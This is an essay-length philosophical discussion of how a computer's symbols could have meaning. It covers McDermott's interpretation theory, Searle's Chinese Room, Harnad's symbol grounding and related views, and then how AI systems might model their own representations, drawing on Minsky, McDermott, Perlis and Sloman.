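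Searle's wall argument is different from the Chinese Room. Searle (2002) separates the question of whether the brain is a digital computer from the question of whether the mind is a program, and the wall argument addresses the first. It still threatens McDermott's position, because if it is up to us whether a thing contains symbols at all, it is hard to see how their meaning could not be up to us too.

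McDermott answers with a definition of a computer, which Stenberg sets out. An input decoding, C_I, pairs some of a system's physical states with inputs, and an output decoding, C_O, pairs some of them with outputs. Relative to these decodings, a system computes a function F if, whenever it is in a state S with C_I(S) = x, this *causes* it to be in a later state S′ such that

C_O(S′) = F(x)

The wall fails because of the word "causes". Searle can pair the molecules' movements with the steps that WordStar goes through when somebody types "a", but nothing ensures that the wall would have done something different if the person had typed "b", as a real word processor would have. McDermott also suggests a continuity requirement, that small disturbances should usually make little difference to the output. If somebody leans on the wall and warms it slightly, the molecules move differently and the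 pairing becomes useless. Akman (2003), in *Reading McDermott*, considers this a clever argument that leaves it to people who make claims like Searle's to show that their walls meet the requirement.

I can decipher any page of random letters as a page of *Hamlet* if the key is as long as the message and I am allowed to work it out after seeing the page. All of the Shakespeare is then in my key. Similarly, the scheme that pairs molecules with WordStar would have to contain all of the word processing. Cummins tried to exclude the same trick by demanding that interpretations be direct.

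We still have some freedom in how we decode a system. Stenberg points out that we could take an ordinary computer's input to be whether it is plugged in, and its output to be whether it hums. It would then compute the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. But he thinks that very few decodings make any given object a computer, and that for a digital computer, the familiar pairing of voltages with 0s and 1s is the simplest decoding that preserves the structure of what happens inside it.

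A real computer presents a harder case. Suppose a program simulates the Battle of Waterloo by updating thousands of numbers, and someone discovers that the same numbers, interpreted differently, describe the price of coffee. Both interpretations are consistent with every causal step in the machine. The program has no camera or arms, so input and output soundness do little to distinguish the interpretations.

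It would be an astonishing coincidence if the coffee market matched every charge and retreat, but that makes the problem rare without solving it. A better reply is to ask where the numbers came from. In a passage that Akman quotes, McDermott says that if symbols denote anything, they do so through "the right kind of causal chains". Somebody typed in the number of French guns from a book, and the book's figure can be traced through other records to the guns, while no such chain connects the number to coffee.

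Sloman explains why a chain this long can be enough. A program with only a screen and keyboard, unlike one with cameras and mechanical arms, depends on what others tell it, but it can still refer to the world that way, much as palaeontologists can refer to animals they will never see. With no causal links at all, he argues, a thinker could have thoughts about some abstract possible world but not about particular things in ours. If so, a randomly written program that happened to fit both Waterloo and the coffee market would be about neither. It is still unclear what makes a causal chain the right kind, and Slezak calls a very similar question "the big question" for theories that connect symbols to the world by their causes.

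Sloman also found a rival interpretation that applies to nearly every computer. It takes 1 to mean "false" and 0 to mean "true", and exchanges "and" with "or". Every truth table still comes out right, so the circuits alone don't determine which value means "true". For the jumping robot, the sensors seem to determine this. If they set (CAR-COMING) to 1 when a car is coming, then under the swapped interpretation the robot represents that no car is coming whenever one is, and input soundness fails. Taking (CAR-COMING) to mean "no car is coming" would restore input soundness. But variants like this are unimportant, because a 1 would then mean that it is *false* that no car is coming, which is equivalent to the original reading.

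### Is the interpretation relative to an observer?

McDermott calls the interpretation an analytical tool, which sounds a lot like Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance towards an animal or a machine means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and Dennett thinks we are justified in doing so whenever it makes the behaviour easier to predict or explain. Many readers have concluded that, for Dennett, beliefs exist only in the interpretation of the person making the predictions. He denied this and insisted that the patterns behind successful predictions are real.

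McDermott's conditions concern what happens inside the machine, so his view differs even from the more realistic reading of Dennett. Sloman imagines a program that consists of a huge table of answers, written by a programmer who foresaw all our questions. It would pass our tests, and someone who looked only at its behaviour might well take the intentional stance towards it. But it could not answer a question that the programmer had not foreseen. It also does not infer one truth from another, so inferential soundness cannot apply to it. Sloman recommends what Dennett calls the design stance, which considers how a system produces its behaviour.

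It is less clear whether McDermott's account avoids depending on observers altogether. He compares a decoding to a frame of reference in physics. A train's speed depends on the frame, but given a frame, the speed is a fact, even if nobody has thought of using that frame. Stenberg is not sure that this answers Searle, since McDermott admits that no decoding is *the* correct one, which seems to leave the choice to us.

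McDermott wants to explain consciousness by the symbols that a system uses to represent itself. The explanation would be circular if a conscious observer had to decide what those symbols meant, so it works only if one interpretation of a system can be objectively more coherent than another. Stenberg finds "a lot of hand-waving" at this point, but he is persuaded anyway. He says our interests affect which questions we ask about frogs and what sort of explanation will satisfy us. The same is true of the rest of science, and he thinks that degree of objectivity is enough.

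McDermott's example of the reflex that uses signals from the inner ear to keep our eyes on a target while our head moves gives this some support. Searle thinks we should describe the reflex in purely biological terms, without mentioning computation. McDermott replies that it evolved because the information it provides to the visual system is valuable. He might therefore predict that an octopus has such a reflex too, although its nervous system is completely different from ours. Biologists can check this prediction, so the interpretation is more than a way of talking.

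It may still be impossible to define harmony in physical terms. Akman wishes McDermott had compared his proposal with the work of Donald Davidson, who thought that rationality is central to what we mean by belief and that nothing in physics corresponds to it. If the same is true of harmony, there will be no formula for the most harmonious interpretation, and ties like the frog's could be common.

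### Does this meet Cummins's requirement?

McDermott rejects the requirement if it means that symbols get their meaning from being understood. Knowing what the symbols mean, he says, "plays no role". His account does better on the weaker requirement, that a theory of meaning should help explain what a system can do. The robot avoids cars because its symbols, under the interpretation, are mostly true and lead to suitable actions. The interpretation can explain this without having a functional role. Similarly, the fit between a key and a lock explains why this key opens this door, although the fit is not a part of either and does not push the bolt.

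Cummins raises a more troublesome objection in *Interpretational Semantics*. He argues against theories on which a state represents whatever it covaries with, meaning whatever it reliably occurs with. Cognitive scientists want to use representation to explain how a system gets into states that covary with the world, and they can't if representation is covariation. Input soundness comes close to covariation. If (CAR-COMING) means that a car is coming mainly because it usually appears when one is, we learn little from hearing that the robot detects cars by representing them.

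McDermott can partly answer this objection, because he holds that the meaning of each symbol depends on the interpretation of the whole system. The robot's symbols for edges, sizes and movements can explain how it arrives at (CAR-COMING), and why it fails to in fog. But the objection also applies to the whole set of symbols. If the right interpretation is more or less the one that makes the robot count as successful, then "its symbols are mostly true" is a poor explanation of its overall success.

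He also deliberately left unanswered the last of his four questions from 1983, which was how to get machines to think about their own symbols the way people do. His view makes this question harder in one respect, which Stenberg illustrates with a variation on the office computer that lists itself in its inventory. An employee runs the same program on the same data at home, on a physically identical computer. One entry in the office computer's inventory refers to the computer running the program, but the same entry in the home computer refers to the office computer, several miles away. Everything inside the two computers is the same, so neither could find out which one it was by examining its own symbols.

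## Searle and Harnad: meaning must be intrinsic to the system

McDermott accepted that the meanings of a robot's symbols could lie outside the robot. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, and the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, deny that a mind could work that way. On their view, if (CAR-COMING) is about cars only under an interpretation that the robot neither contains nor could consult, the symbol means nothing to the robot, even if the robot promptly jumps out of the way.

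Philosophers use the word intentionality for the way thoughts and symbols are about things. A shopping list has *derived* intentionality, because its marks are about milk only thanks to the people who write and read them. A thought about milk has *original* intentionality if it is about milk without anybody interpreting it. Moisl's *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning* describes a long Western tradition in which words take their meaning from concepts, and concepts are meaningful by themselves because they connect the mind to the world. Searle thinks computers, like the shopping list, have only derived intentionality, because any meaning in their symbols comes from their programmers and users. He thinks that when people say an automatic door knows when to open, they are only extending their own purposes to their tools.

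Calling a meaning "intrinsic" can mean either that it doesn't depend on what any observer thinks or that it is available to the system itself. A symbol in a frog's brain could be about insects whatever biologists believe, and the frog might still not understand what the symbol is about. McDermott claims that meaning in his robots is independent of observers, since he thinks one interpretation fits best whether or not anyone has found it. Searle wants meaning to be available to the system, and he complains that a computer's symbols have no interpretation "as far as the computer is concerned".

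### The Chinese Room

Searle was criticizing claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they will say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could do the same because they had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that such a program understood the story and explained how people understand stories.

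Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call what he hands back the answers. In time, his answers look as good from outside as a native speaker's, and as good as those he gives to questions about English stories. But he understands only the English stories. He is doing everything a computer following the same rules would do, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

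The argument can be set out like this:

1. A program is purely formal: its rules apply to symbols because of their shape.
2. Minds have contents: a thought about hamburgers means something to the person who has it.
3. Form by itself is not sufficient for meaning.
4. So running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls the narrow conclusion, and it is narrower than people often suppose. Searle says machines can obviously think, because people are machines, and he allows that an artificial machine with the right causal powers could think too. He denies only that the program alone is enough. McDermott might agree that form is not sufficient for meaning, since his conditions require sensors that are usually right. He and Searle would then disagree about what else is needed.

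### What the man in the room can tell

Searle finds it "quite obvious" that he understands no Chinese in the room. He doesn't need introspection to support this, though it sounds like an introspective report. If someone asked him in English whether the customer in the story ate the hamburger, he would not know that the story had a hamburger in it. So he doesn't understand Chinese on any ordinary test.

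The step from the man to the computer is much less secure. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and it is the whole system that understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and notes and work outdoors. The whole system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that such a man would be like Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde. Mr. Hyde carries out a process in his head called Dr. Jekyll. Hyde knows no Chinese, but McCarthy thinks Jekyll does, provided Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding. McDermott also treats the man and the running program as different systems. Computers constantly use one program to run another, and in a later letter McCarthy warned against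 confusing what a program can do with what the machine or another program can do.

Searle insists that if the man doesn't understand, no part of him could. This doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things the person can't. A person's visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, though most people could not do the geometry if they tried. Introspection doesn't help Searle either, because people can't introspect early visual processing, and the man might be equally unaware of what a second process in his head understood.

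If introspective reports counted as evidence, there would be two to consider, the man's and the program's. McCarthy (1990), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, argues that a program able to hold a sensible general conversation would have to observe its own "mental" state and generate sentences about it. If asked in Chinese whether it understood Chinese, the program would say yes, as a native speaker would. Searle could fairly distrust this answer, since the program would give it whether or not it understood, but the man's "no" is no better as evidence about the program.

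None of this shows that Jekyll understands Chinese. Searle is right that the systems reply begs the question if the only evidence for it is that the answers are good. Later, in The New York Review of Books, he objected that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. His opponent answered that nobody had claimed they did, because the systems reply is about the larger system. The thought experiment doesn't settle what that system understands.

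### What Searle thinks is missing

Searle's objection is that a computer's symbols have no meaning for the computer, not that it lacks knowledge of what they stand for. He does say that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But he argues that when a computer prints "4" in answer to "2 plus 2 equals?", the numeral has no meaning for the computer, and "second-order information" about what it means would only be more symbols.

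So neither the file that pairs the chess robot's S with the English word "pawn" nor an elaborate self-model would satisfy him. He wants the robot to be thinking about pawns when it uses S, as people think about pawns without having any beliefs about their inner symbols. He and McDermott therefore disagree about whether using a symbol correctly, in the way a programmed robot can, could ever amount to thinking about something.

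Searle explains human understanding biologically, expecting it to depend on the brain's chemistry just as photosynthesis and lactation depend on their own specific chemistry. He points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated adding machine does add, so the dispute is about whether a simulation of understanding would also understand.

Some critics proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes and the program with a man who turns the taps, and asked where the understanding was. One could ask the same about the neurons, since none of them understands Chinese. Searle is sure that the brain has causal powers that the pipes lack, but he doesn't identify them or explain how they make a thought be about hamburgers rather than hot dogs. Cummins requires a theory of meaning to support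 explanations, and Searle's account leaves out nearly everything needed to do that.

### Does form leave meaning open?

In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer argues that form is not sufficient for meaning, using results in mathematical logic rather than anyone's introspection. The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic are true of the natural numbers, but also of structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Schweizer asks how a program for processing Chinese could give each character a unique meaning if even such a precise system can't single out the natural numbers.

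In a 1990 article in *Scientific American*, Searle made a similar claim with a more colourful example, in which the man gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese characters as chess moves, while somebody at the window takes them for stock market predictions. Searle wrote that there was no limit to the interpretations one could assign.

McCarthy replied that this is false for texts of any substantial length. Like McDermott, he appealed to code-breaking, noting that simple substitution ciphers in English generally have only one solution once they are longer than about 20 letters. Someone who decides that the character for "dog" means IBM has to keep that meaning in every later sentence, and can do so only by inventing a language whose description is about as long as the text. Similarly, he thought that two substantially different interpretations of the memory of a computer that converses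 in Chinese, each giving its own account of the computer's beliefs and goals, were about as likely to both explain its behaviour as all the air in a room is to collect at one end.

McCarthy can accept that strange interpretations exist. He needs only the claim that no reasonably simple rival will fit a long conversation, which is very plausible. If so, the interpretation isn't up to the person reading the output. But people who solve ciphers already have a language and know a great deal about dogs and share prices. The program in the room lacks this outside knowledge, so even if only one interpretation fits, that doesn't show that the meaning is available to the program.

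### The dictionary

Harnad illustrates this difference with a dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would look up each character and find only more characters. An experienced code-breaker might eventually make progress by drawing on a first language and experience of the real world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that a mind made only of symbols would be in the same position. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a symbol's meaning could rest on something other than more meaningless symbols.

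Language models, which learn largely from text, are in something like this position and have since become fluent in Chinese. But Searle granted fluency from the start and denied that it was enough for understanding.

Some researchers thought that the remedy was to build the symbol system first and then plug in a camera. Harnad objects that finding the horses in what the camera delivers is most of the problem. He proposes to build upwards from the senses:

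1. *Iconic representations.* A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system forms an analogue copy of it. By superimposing two copies and registering the mismatch, the system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. It can do this without knowing what they are, and no inner viewer has to look at the copies.
2. *Categorical representations.* Copies are not enough for recognising something *as* a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into the copies of other things. The system has to filter out the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. It would have to learn most of these features, and Harnad suggests a neural network that adjusts its connections when it hears the right name.
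3. *Names.* The system attaches an arbitrary symbol, "horse", to whatever passes the filter.
4. *Descriptions.* The system combines names. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, then so is "zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this description to recognise the first one they met.

Harnad thinks names become meaningful when the system can combine them by rules into propositions, such as that one category belongs to another. Until then, the name "horse" is only a response that horses produce. He doesn't claim that the copies or filters mean anything, and a copy no more means a horse than a camera image does. Grounding in his sense therefore requires both a link to the world and a language-like system of symbols. He expects the rest of a natural language to come from combining grounded names. This works well for "zebra", but it is hard to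 see which visible features would combine to give the meaning of "promise" or "seventeen".

### What grounding gives the system

Harnad offers two tests for whether a system's meanings are its own. The system must be a genuine symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A robot that passed both would have symbols whose meanings did not depend on an interpreter. He admits that this would not guarantee "subjective meaning", but considers it the closest we can hope to get if the robot's abilities are on the scale of a person's.

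Grounding is more than a causal link. Room temperature causes changes in a thermostat, but a thermostat could not find a zebra from a description. Grounding is still a form of correct use, though, and a grounded robot can use "horse" correctly without representing it as a representation or having any belief about what it stands for.

In 1980, Searle imagined himself inside a robot. Some of the Chinese characters that reach him come from a camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs. He knows none of this, so he concludes that the robot sees nothing and intends nothing. This argument can be partly answered because Harnad's copies and filters are not symbols, and Searle could not replace them by following rules about shapes. Searle would do only part of the robot's work, so his ignorance would be even weaker evidence about the whole robot than it was before.

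A more serious difficulty is explaining which of its many causes a symbol refers to. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, points out that the word "gold" is causally related to the metal but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Drawing on Hilary Putnam's later work, he argues that the word picks out the metal partly because the speaker wants to refer to it. A computer that starts with meaningless symbols has no desires yet, so it could never begin to ground them. If its symbols were meaningful from the start, there would be nothing to explain by learning. Müller concludes that anyone who thinks the mind is a computer has to accept that some meaning is innate.

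This is a good argument against bare causal links, but Harnad's learner also gets corrected. A teacher who accepts "gold" for rings and nuggets, and rejects it for shops and textbooks, narrows down which cause the word refers to without the learner having to intend anything. Müller could reply that the learner then depends on the teacher's intentions. But an animal can learn which berries make it sick by eating them, and that correction doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

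### Could relations among symbols be enough?

Searle once asked whether anyone would say outright that syntax is really the same as meaning. William Rapaport does in "Semantics as Syntax" (*APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers*, 2017), where he argues that suitable symbol manipulation is enough for a computer to understand natural language.

Rapaport uses "syntax" for any relations among the items in a single system. Semantics relates two systems, the one we want to understand and the one we understand it in terms of. To explain what a symbol means, we can occasionally point to the thing, but more often we have to describe it in further symbols. On Rapaport's view, a mind always has to use further symbols, because it relates its inner symbols for words to its inner symbols for the things it perceives. Both sets of symbols are in the same head, so the relations between them count as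 syntax.

This is a sensible account of how a system understands *public words*. The chess robot could understand "pawn" by connecting its inner symbol for the word with S, which it already uses for the pawns it sees. But this doesn't explain what makes S itself about pawns. Some symbols may get all their meaning from their relations to other symbols. Rapaport describes a system of meaningless marks in which the rules allow moves from F2(A, B) to A, from F2(A, B) to B, and from A and B together to F2(A, B). Anything that obeys these rules behaves like "and", and it seems to have no further meaning. "Hamburger" is different, because a network of relations that fits hamburgers might also fit something else on another planet.

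His claim about what the system can do from the inside is better supported. It can't check S against the pawns themselves, only against other inner states, some of which pawns have caused. Harnad's robot has the same limit. He and Harnad could agree about nearly everything that goes on inside the robot and still disagree about whether the outside causes are part of what its symbols mean.

### Cummins and the problem's assumptions

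Harnad's problem arises because the shape of a symbol is arbitrary. Nothing about the mark "horse" suits it to horses, so something else has to tie it to them. The theory of content in Cummins's 1996 book gives him a reason to deny that representations in general have this problem. He holds that a representation's content comes from its own structure, as a map's does, so the chess program's array represents position P3 because it shares P3's structure. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, notes that much of the book discusses theories that derive content from use or causes, to try to show that a different sort of theory is needed. If Cummins is right, a symbol can't get its content from links to the world, though those links would still help determine its target.

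Content of this kind is intrinsic in a very strong sense, but it would not satisfy Searle, because a map's structure is intrinsic to it and the map still understands nothing. The theory also leaves the problem in place for symbols that really are arbitrary, such as |cow|, which in Cummins's example does little except call up stored knowledge about cows. If use has to rule out unwanted matches of structure, as it seemed to for the chess program's array, the theory may have to include the system's interactions with the world after all.

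Schweizer would drop a different assumption. He accepts that symbol manipulation can't produce original intentionality, but he denies that people have any. Searle is conscious of the meanings of English words, and in Schweizer's view this explains why he has the impression that his thoughts are about things, but doesn't show that they are. Physicists kept the word "atom" after they found that atoms were divisible, and he thinks psychologists can likewise keep the word "mind" without the old idea that minds have intrinsic content. They could still say that a state represents something when this is a convenient description, as one might say that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the room's temperature.

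He is right that the impression proves little, since a robot's self-model could produce the same report whatever its symbols meant. But his alternative has a serious drawback. He accepts that if talk about content is only a convenience, nobody can be mistaken about what an inner state is really about. The chess robot's error about the half-hidden bishop would then be an error only under a description we found useful. And when a person reports that she is thinking of a pawn, no independent fact about the content of her thought would make her report correct.

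## How a system models its own representing

In 1983 McDermott left open how a machine could think about its own symbols. He later answered that the machine needs a model of itself that includes how it represents things, and several other AI researchers share this view in some form. On this view, a system understands its representations to the extent that it models them. Searle would object that the model is only more symbols, which do nothing to give the original ones their meaning. But a robot that can tell when its camera is unreliable can do things that other robots can't, wherever the meaning of its symbols comes from.

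### Minsky's models of models

Minsky worked out the basic scheme in a paper that he kept revising from about 1954 and reprinted in 1968. When a man, M, answers questions about the world, W, Minsky supposes that some mechanism inside the man serves as his model of it. He calls this model W*, where the asterisk means "model of". The man is part of the world, so W* includes M*, a model of the man himself. The man can also answer questions about his models, and for this he needs models of them:

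- "Will this shelf hold the books?" He answers from W*.
- "How tall am I?" He answers from M*.
- "Do I know much about carpentry?" He has to describe W* in general terms, which takes a model of W*, called W**.
- "What kind of thing am I?" He has to describe M* in general terms, which takes M**.

M** describes the man only by describing M*. If M* is crude, even a careful answer about his own nature will be crude too.

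These levels are not separate parts of the head. A man may have to run through his model of Paris and find where it is incomplete to say whether he would get lost there. W** then uses W* the way a program uses a subroutine, so W** contains W* in one sense, but W* also contains W** in another, because the man's models are part of the world he knows about. Minsky concluded that "contained in" was too simple a notion for programs, and he admitted that he could not supply the details.

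Minsky argues that a model can contain a model of itself without needing unlimited space, because the inner model can be much simpler than the outer one, and the model inside that can be empty. Even a complete self-description is possible, since programmers can construct a Turing machine that prints one and also carries out any other computation they like. The machine could not analyse each of its steps as it took them, because it would never get past the first, but with enough memory it could examine a record of some earlier state in full detail.

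McDermott, by contrast, calls a complete self-model incoherent. He imagines a robot next to a bomb with a lit fuse. To predict whether it will roll away in time, the robot might simulate itself on a faster processor. But the simulated robot would also look for a faster processor on which to simulate itself, and so on. The two claims are compatible, because a robot can hold a complete description of itself without being able to use it to predict a decision that depends on the prediction. Akman compares the problem to Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which we can discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a higher-level language. The comparison is loose, because Tarski's difficulty was with truth, and we can say other things in English about English sentences. A robot that records its camera's output from a second ago runs into neither problem.

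Minsky also thought that whether a system can examine a process depends partly on how it runs that process. A pianist who has just memorised the rules of musical notation can play a piece very slowly by consulting the rules for every note. With practice, she builds special machinery for the task and stops consulting them. Minsky compared this to compiling a program, which means translating it in advance into instructions the computer can run directly. While she still consults the rules, the pianist can look at the next step before she takes it. Later, she can usually still say what the marks stand for, but she no longer needs to do so to play. If inner symbols are similar, a system may use a symbol skilfully while thinking very little about it.

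### Deciding when to stop planning

A self-model can be far more modest than M**. One of McDermott's examples is a robot that has to decide how long to plan before it acts. More planning usually gives a better plan, but it also takes time. Let t_P be the time the robot spends planning, P(t_P) the plan its planner produces in that time, and t_E(p) the time the robot needs to carry out a plan p. To finish as early as possible, it should choose the t_P that minimises

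t_P + t_E(P(t_P))

Suppose the robot delivers parcels around an office building, and has learned from earlier rounds how long its routes take after different amounts of planning. The numbers here are invented:

| Planning time (seconds) | Expected delivery time (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 240 | 250 |
| 20 | 210 | 230 |
| 40 | 195 | 235 |
| 80 | 190 | 270 |

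Of these options, the robot should plan for 20 seconds. Another 20 seconds of planning would save only 15 seconds of driving.

The function t_E concerns the robot's wheels and the building's corridors, and it would be the same if a different planner had chosen the route. P models the planner itself by estimating what the robot's own reasoning will produce if it runs for a given time. The robot doesn't need to know the plans in advance, because a table of average times that combines P with t_E is enough.

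The estimate can be wrong. If the robot's processor slows to half its usual speed, 20 seconds of planning will produce only what 10 seconds used to, and the whole job will take 260 seconds instead of the 250 it would take with 40 seconds of planning. The robot will keep stopping too early until it updates its table.

A plan is a representation, so in a sense the table is about the robot's representations. But it covers only how long plans take to produce and carry out, not what any part of a plan stands for or whether the plan is based on an accurate map. Many useful self-models have this limit. McDermott mentions robots that watch their own grippers and have to predict a block's path differently when they are holding it. He also imagines a spacecraft that models itself as one rigid cylinder, although its shape is more complicated and it has loose parts inside. Neither the robots nor the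 spacecraft have to represent anything as a representation.

### One report, two uses

To model its own representing, a system needs information *about* its representations as well as the information they carry. Suppose the chess robot's vision system produces the report "pawn at x, y, z", where x, y and z give a position in space. In a version of the example that McDermott uses, this report goes both to a decision-maker, which chooses moves, and to a perception tuner, which tries to improve the robot's vision. Here is what might happen if the piece is really a half-hidden bishop:

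1. The decision-maker takes the report as news about the board. It adds a pawn to its record of the position and plans a capture.
2. The perception tuner takes the same report as news about the vision system. It records that the vision system reported a pawn at that place, at that time and in yellow light.
3. The robot's arm reaches for the piece, and its touch sensors detect a bishop.
4. The decision-maker replaces the pawn with a bishop in its record and chooses another move. It has no more use for the original report.
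5. The tuner keeps the report, together with the fact that it was false. After several similar mistakes it marks reports of pawns as doubtful in yellow light.
6. In the next game the light is yellow again and the vision system reports a pawn. The decision-maker asks for a closer look before it accepts the report.

The decision-maker has normal access to the vision system, and the tuner has introspective access. McDermott calls the ability to treat the output both ways "detaching" a module from the normal flow of information. He thinks it was a key step in the evolution of intelligence, because a brain that remembers a misleading signal may be able to work out the truth immediately the next time it receives one.

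The robot distinguishes appearance from reality when it keeps a report that it no longer treats as true. At step 4, the decision-maker just swaps one piece for another. But if the closer look at step 6 reveals a bishop while the camera still reports a pawn, the robot can represent that the piece looks like a pawn but is a bishop.

McDermott (2014), in *The Logic of Qualia*, puts the requirement in terms of logic. A system that corrects its perceptions has to reason about its own acts of judgement, and so it has to treat the formulas of its inner language as objects. For the chess robot, the difference is roughly between these two formulas:

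PAWN(x, y, z)

REPORTED(vision, t, "PAWN(x, y, z)")

The robot can reject the first formula and go on accepting the second, because the second only *mentions* the claim about the pawn.

Engineers can often correct errors without having the system represent its own reports. A camera's automatic exposure compensates for dim light, and a designer could build a fixed correction for yellow light into the robot's vision system, much as McDermott thinks evolution did for the archer fish. These mechanisms respond to conditions that cause errors, but they keep no record that stands for a particular report. The tuner's log does contain such records, and the tuner uses them because of which reports they stand for. Some cases are borderline, such as a program that keeps only a running average of how often its sensors disagree.

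A robot's designer also largely decides which stages of perception are open to introspection. People are aware of the depth their brains compute from the small shifts between their two eyes' images, but not of the shifts themselves. Two flat pictures in a stereoscope therefore look solid even to a person who knows they are flat. McDermott describes one robot that might be aware of the shifts and decline to infer depth, and another that might be aware only of the final conclusion that it is looking at two flat pictures. He suspects the second would be easier to build than a robot like us.

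Training can move the boundary a little. If you look at two people of similar height at different distances, you can imagine one horizontal line touching the top of the nearer person's head and another at their feet. The more distant person will usually fit between the lines with room to spare. Artists practise noticing such things, which requires them to treat their own visual field almost as a picture. McDermott can easily imagine creatures that see as well as we do but could never learn to do this, because they would see every imagined line as a line out in space.

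The tuner may have information about the vision system that the robot as a whole lacks. McDermott takes "the robot" to mean whatever we are talking to when we talk to it, though he calls this move slightly dubious. By this standard, a tuner with no link to the robot's speech could make the robot's vision excellent without enabling the robot to say how anything looks. People may well have many mechanisms like this, which monitor perception but never contribute to anything we could report.

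### Telling a symbol from what it stands for

The computer scientist Donald Perlis gives mistakes an even larger role in *An Error-Theory of Consciousness* (1994), which starts from the observation that nobody confuses a symbol with the thing it stands for ("the symboled"). I can change the thought "this is a dog" to "this is a wolf", but that doesn't change the dog. To notice that I was wrong about the dog, I have to represent both the animal and my earlier belief about it. Perlis calls this double representation and compares it to quotation. Someone who can do it knows that "Ralph" is a word in their thoughts and that it stands for a man in the world.

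Perlis thinks this is missing from Searle's Chinese Room. In his view, understanding a word means tying it to part of one's model of the world. Searle's rule book apparently contains no model of the room and nothing to indicate that the characters stand for things outside it. So Perlis agrees that there may be no understanding in the room, but he blames that particular program and leaves open whether a better one would understand. Of the AI researchers discussed so far, he comes closest to making metarepresentation a condition of understanding anything.

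He also suggests that someone who lost the distinction between appearance and reality would no longer think, and would only record inputs and react to them. He knew of no patient with such a disorder. Young children provide a better test. Perlis cites work by the psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues, who had children handle a sponge that looks like a rock. Many three-year-olds then said that it was a sponge and that it also *looked* like a sponge. Some psychologists think the children misunderstand the question. But if the usual reading is correct, the children have beliefs about sponges and rocks before they can reliably separate how a thing looks from what it is. They are plainly thinking, so thought doesn't depend on having the distinction in full.

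Perlis could reply that the children have a simpler form of it. He credits a raccoon with this simpler form because it rubs the water out of its eyes when it leaves a lake and doesn't take the world itself to be watery. This is weak evidence, since the raccoon might rub its eyes whenever they are wet, without representing anything about its own view.

In *Consciousness as Self-Function*, Perlis goes further, arguing that consciousness requires "strong" self-reference, a kind of self-modelling in which a process takes note of itself. He conjectures that "amazing" structures in the brain make this possible. Such a process would be a bare "I", which he thinks every experience needs, since a pain, for example, is always somebody's pain.

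There is something special about thinking of oneself as "I". The philosopher John Perry, whom Perlis cites, once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He already believed, correctly, that the shopper was making a mess, but he stopped only when he realised that *he* was the shopper.

McDermott's theory uses more ordinary machinery. His robot's model of the world includes a symbol, R, for the robot itself, and he insists that there is nothing mysterious about "itself". When the robot detects an object, it records that R knows the object is there. When it has a plan, it assumes that R will carry it out. On this account, Perry had a symbol for the messy shopper that had no link to his own movements, and he then identified it with his R. R would also help the two identical computers in Stenberg's example, whose inventories both listed the office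 machine. A symbol used the way the robot uses R refers to whichever computer is running the program, so in the copy at home it would refer to that copy. The copy would still have to examine its surroundings to find out where it was.

A system can distinguish its symbols from what they stand for without strong self-reference. It needs R, a way to quote its own symbols, and a way to discover that it was wrong. Perlis may be right that consciousness requires more than this, although he concedes that it "remains to be seen" how self-modelling could feel like anything.

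### Concepts that fit only one system

So far, a programmer could have supplied the robot's concepts for its own states, such as "report" and "vision system". In 2003 Sloman and the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley considered what would happen if a system developed such concepts by itself. Their account, which Chrisley and Sloman (2016) call virtual machine functionalism, treats experiences as states of a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a machine that software, such as an operating system, creates on a computer's hardware.

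Suppose that monitors inside robot A sample the activity of its vision system, and that a learning program sorts the samples into groups by similarity, without being told which groups to form. After a few months the program has formed twenty groups, and A classifies its current state as a 7. What "7" means to A depends on how that group differs from the other nineteen and on the history that produced them all. Robot B has gone through the same process and has twenty groups of its own.

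According to Sloman and Chrisley, robot A cannot sensibly ask whether robot B is in state 7, because A's concept of state 7 applies only to what A's monitors detect in A. They hold that this would be true even if the two robots had the same design and identical histories. A can ask only whether B is in a state that is related to B as state 7 is related to A. The robots can share the public word "red" for the surfaces of tomatoes, however, because each can look at the same tomato and correct the other.

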